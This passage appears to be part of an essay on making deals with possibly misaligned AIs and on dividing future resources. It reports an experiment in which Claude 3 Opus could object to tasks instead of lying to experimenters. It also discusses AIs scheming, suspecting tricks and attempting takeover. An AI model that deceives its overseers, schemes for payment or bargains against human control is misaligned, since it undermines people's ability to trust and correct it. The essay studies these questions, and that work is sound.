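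Researchers have tried a deal on a very small scale. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish gave the language model Claude 3 Opus the option to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In one version, objecting could also earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to raise the objection directly with Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic. The experiment is some evidence that a model can respond to a cooperative option, but little evidence about whether AIs would accept a share of the future instead of trying to take over.

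### Objections to these promises

An AI company does not own the galaxies it would be promising. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people alive today have no authority over far-future resources, and that most of them may underestimate the risk and refuse to give anything in exchange. A reader of Finnveden's notes worried that companies would damage the credibility of human promises by making ones they could not guarantee.

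AIs also have good reason to suspect that an offer is a trick. Developers control what AIs see, can erase their memories and often test them in fake situations. Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought have therefore proposed that companies adopt formal honesty policies. Developers would mark genuine offers with a signal they never used for deception, and would compensate AIs when a safety test had required deceiving them. The disadvantage, according to Transformer, is that many existing tests and training methods depend on lying to the AI.

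People can't easily check the AI's side of the bargain either. They can verify a confession or a security flaw immediately, but they may not know for years whether an AI has refrained from plotting a takeover. Payment can also encourage the wrong behavior, since an AI that can earn $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme more to produce more evidence.

Deals with AIs might be useful only for a short period. *A taxonomy of barriers* describes a rapid jump in ability. Before the jump, developers can get everything they need from an AI without paying it, and afterwards even $100 billion would not persuade it to cooperate. The essay also considers an early AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over digital minds. Paying it would increase the share of resources used for harm, so people might prefer to risk a takeover by a later AI with better values. But if an AI wants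 something harmless and very cheap, withholding it until the AI cooperates may be wrong.

None of these objections rules out every deal. They are strongest against promising large shares of the universe and weakest against small, immediate payments for help that people can check. These small payments barely change how the universe is eventually divided, but they could make it more likely that people are still around to take part in the division.

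### Which part of a split future to improve

On a linear view, the formula W = s·q + (1 − s)·r shows where effort would add the most value. The table gives the gain from raising the intended share s, the value-efficiency q of that share, or the value-efficiency r of the proxy's share by one percentage point.

| Starting point | Gain from raising s | Gain from raising q | Gain from raising r |
|---|---|---|---|
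| s = 0.5, q = 1, r = 0 | 0.01 | none possible | 0.005 |
| s = 0.5, q = 0.03, r = 0 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| s = 0.99, q = 0.03, r = 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| s = 0.01, q = 1, r = −0.02 | 0.0102 | none possible | 0.0099 |

Winning more resources is a good aim for people who would use them well. Forethought suggests temporarily banning claims on resources in space, so that nobody divides them too early, and preventing any one company or country from dominating advanced AI. But if people would get only 3% of the value their share could produce, better understanding what is valuable could do far more good than gaining more galaxies.

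One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that, if people avoid existential catastrophe, most of the remaining value depends on whether humanity completes a thorough process of reflection and what percentage of resources people then use as it recommends. MacAskill and Assadi likewise want widespread moral reflection before decisions become permanent. They also propose that major treaties on space and digital rights expire unless governments renew them. Cotton-Barratt objects that they never show that pursuing such projects would do more good on average than following Maxipok. We can't settle this from the table either, because nobody knows how much effort it takes to raise q by a point.

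People with satiable views have less to gain once they have enough. A reserve like the one in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give them most of what they want and take almost nothing from people with a linear view. Anyone unsure which view is correct therefore has a strong reason to support it. A similar reserve for AIs with modest wants could make them less likely to attempt a takeover.

After that, people who count goods and bads separately would care almost entirely about preventing harm. If they also put a low limit on goods and none on bads, they might reject Maxipok altogether. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that on this view, if common-sense utopia is close to the limit on goods, humanity's survival is bad on average when the chance that someone will devote all accessible resources to suffering is more than about one in 10²². They present this as a problem for such views rather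 than as advice.

A commenter replied that futures full of miserable lives are unlikely as long as people can choose to die, except where someone creates suffering as a threat. That reply doesn't cover animals, or digital minds whose owners won't let them die. Their welfare could depend heavily on early laws, and MacAskill and Assadi list the legal status of digital beings among the decisions that could become permanent soon after AGI arrives.
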